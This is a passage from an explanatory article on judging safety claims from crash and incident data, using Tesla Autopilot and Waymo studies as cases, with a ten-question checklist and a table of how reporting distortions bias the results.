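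Tesla also cited newer data of its own. For the last quarter of 2018, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million without, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The comparison covers many miles, but Autopilot may have been used more on safer roads. That difference alone could produce Tesla's figures, even if Autopilot prevented no crashes. Suppose Teslas crash once every 3 million miles on motorways and once every 1.5 million on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 10% of other miles are on motorways, there will be one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without.

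Quality Control Systems cites an insurance study with more modest results. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body that insurers fund, found 13% fewer collision claims when Autopilot was enabled, but no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Insurance Journal that NHTSA's original figure was a "back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency. That seems about right. The figure could help NHTSA decide whether to investigate further, but Tesla was wrong to cite it as proof that Autosteer saves lives.

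### Waymo and human drivers

The mileage problem should be smaller for fully self-driving cars, which Santoro calls the one AI domain largely free of the denominator problem. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while the automated system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use, if they involve an airbag deployment, a tow, a pedestrian or cyclist, a serious injury or specified property damage.

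Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to count crashes with injury or property damage, and found 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the total distance the cars drove rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The crash counts come from a regulator, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated the miles from an industry association's yearly totals and two milestones that Waymo, the largest US operator, had posted on social media. To get from Waymo's miles to the whole industry's, they averaged two estimates of Waymo's share, one of 49%, based on mileage, and one of 68%, which is Waymo's share of crash reports.

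The second estimate is circular. It fairly measures Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, but the study is meant to measure crash rates. The following table shows how the choice of estimate affects the result.

| Waymo's assumed share of all miles | Industry miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles in 2025 | Fall since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | 54% |
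| Average of the two | 187 million | 5.4 | 42% |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | 21% |

Crashes per mile fell in every case, but the drop ranged from a fifth to more than half. If both published shares are accurate and cover the same period, Waymo reports about twice as many crashes per mile as the other companies combined. This could mean that its cars are less safe, that they drive on busier streets, or that Waymo reports a larger share of its crashes.

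None of this shows whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because the study has no human crash rate to compare them with. A comparable rate is hard to find because companies and human drivers report crashes so differently. A company has to tell the regulator about even fairly minor crashes, while two people who dent each other's bumpers may never call the police.

For example, suppose self-driving cars and human drivers are equally safe. Each group has four minor crashes and one airbag crash per million miles, the company reports every crash by its cars, and the police record 40% of the human drivers' minor crashes.

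| Crashes per million miles | Actual rate in both groups | In company reports | In police records of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| With an airbag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |

The self-driving cars seem to crash almost twice as often. This bias makes Waymo look worse, so a study that didn't correct for it and still found fewer crashes would be fairly strong evidence in the company's favour.

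A fairer method is to divide the number of recorded human crashes by the share of crashes that get recorded. This gives the right answer if the share is right. If the police record 40% of minor crashes but the evaluator assumes 30%, the estimated human rate rises to 6.3, and the self-driving cars look 21% safer than human drivers who are in fact equally safe. Readers of such a study should check where the reporting share came from and whether it applies to the cities where the cars drive.

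The other method is to compare only crashes that nearly always leave a record, such as those in which an airbag deployed. This needs no assumption about minor crashes, but it leaves fewer cases to count, and there may be too few fatal crashes to support a conclusion. By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal crashes in 200 million miles could still have a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles. If human drivers on the same roads had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet could be either safer or more dangerous than they are.

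The crash rates for the two groups also need to use the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two cars. If human drivers cover 10 million miles and have 20 two-car collisions with each other, there are 2 crashes per million miles, but the average driver is in 4 crashes per million miles. A self-driving company reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 4. Comparing it with 2 would make the self-driving cars look twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

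The right group of human drivers to compare against also depends on the question. Careful drivers in new cars on the same streets are the right comparison for judging the technology against good driving. To estimate how many crashes a robotaxi service prevents, the evaluator needs to compare it with the people who would otherwise have driven those trips, including some who are tired or drunk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis would subtract the harm that self-driving cars avoid by replacing other cars.

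### Ten questions to ask

These questions apply to any claim that a safeguard worked or failed. Some will have no published answer, which is a reason to trust the claim less.

1. **What did the study count?** Bad answers from a chatbot are not injuries, and crashes are not crashed cars.
2. **What did it divide by?** Every case in the numerator should come from the exposure in the denominator. NHTSA's calculation included 18 crashes by cars with no recorded miles.
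3. **How did the cases reach the people who counted them?** If harmless cases had little chance of reaching them, the share that ended in harm means very little.
4. **Did the fix change who reports, or how hard anyone looks?** A new form, monitor or legal duty can change the count without changing the harm.
5. **What is the fix compared with?** The two groups should have similar users, tasks or roads, and equally complete records.
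6. **When does the count start?** Some cases may have reached the fix too late, and others may have had to survive for some time to be included.
7. **Who chose the test cases, and why?** If they are old failures, the old version should have taken the test again.
8. **How much is missing?** Try assigning all the missing cases or miles first to one side and then to the other.
9. **Which assumption matters most?** Look for inputs that cancel and set them aside, then work out how wrong the remaining ones would have to be to reverse the conclusion.
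10. **Does the original source make the claim?** NHTSA did publish the 40%, but it later denied that the figure measured how well Autosteer worked. Autocar added an error when it wrote that the agency had used mileage for only 14,791 cars, which is in fact the number that NHTSA assumed had Autosteer from the start.

### Which way each distortion pushes

Knowing the direction of a distortion helps an evaluator even if they can't measure its size. If a safeguard appears to work even though every likely distortion makes it look worse, the case for it is stronger than it would be from the figures alone. When distortions push in opposite directions, the evaluator has no reason to assume that they cancel.

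| Distortion | Usual effect on how the fix looks | When the effect is the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the fix by the harmful share of reports | Worse | People report harmless cases more often than harmful ones |
| The fix makes harmed people more likely to report | Worse | It makes them less likely to report, through embarrassment or a hidden form |
| The fix brings in complaints about harmless cases | Better, in an odds ratio or a share of reports | The evaluator counts all complaints as failures |
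| Staff refer the hardest cases upwards | Worse | Staff settle or close hard cases without referring them |
| Late cases dominate the reports | Worse | Late cases drop out of the records |
| Reviewing only open cases | Worse, if failures stay open longest | Failures end quickly and leave the list |
| Counting survival from an earlier starting point | Better | The comparison group has the earlier starting point |
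| Cases must survive to get the fix | Better, if early deaths count against the untreated group | The early deaths are missing from the data, as with Tesla's wrecked cars |
| Use grows and nobody divides by it | Worse | Use shrinks |
| Staff look harder for harm after the fix | Worse | They look harder before it, for example during an investigation |
| Publicity brings in reports | Better, if the publicity came before the fix | The fix itself attracts the publicity |
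| Recent reports have not arrived yet | Better | The evaluator counts by date of report, so old harms appear after the fix |
| The company acts after an unusually bad period | Better | The company acts after an unusually good period |
| The test consists of the old version's failures | Better | It consists of the new version's failures |
| Some exposure is missing from the denominator | Better, if it is missing from before the fix | It is missing from after the fix |
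| People use the fix in easier conditions | Better | They use it mainly when they expect trouble |
| Records of the new system are more complete than those of the comparison group | Worse | The comparison group has the more complete records |
| Nobody can report some of the harms | Better, if the fix does not prevent them | The fix prevents mainly those harms |
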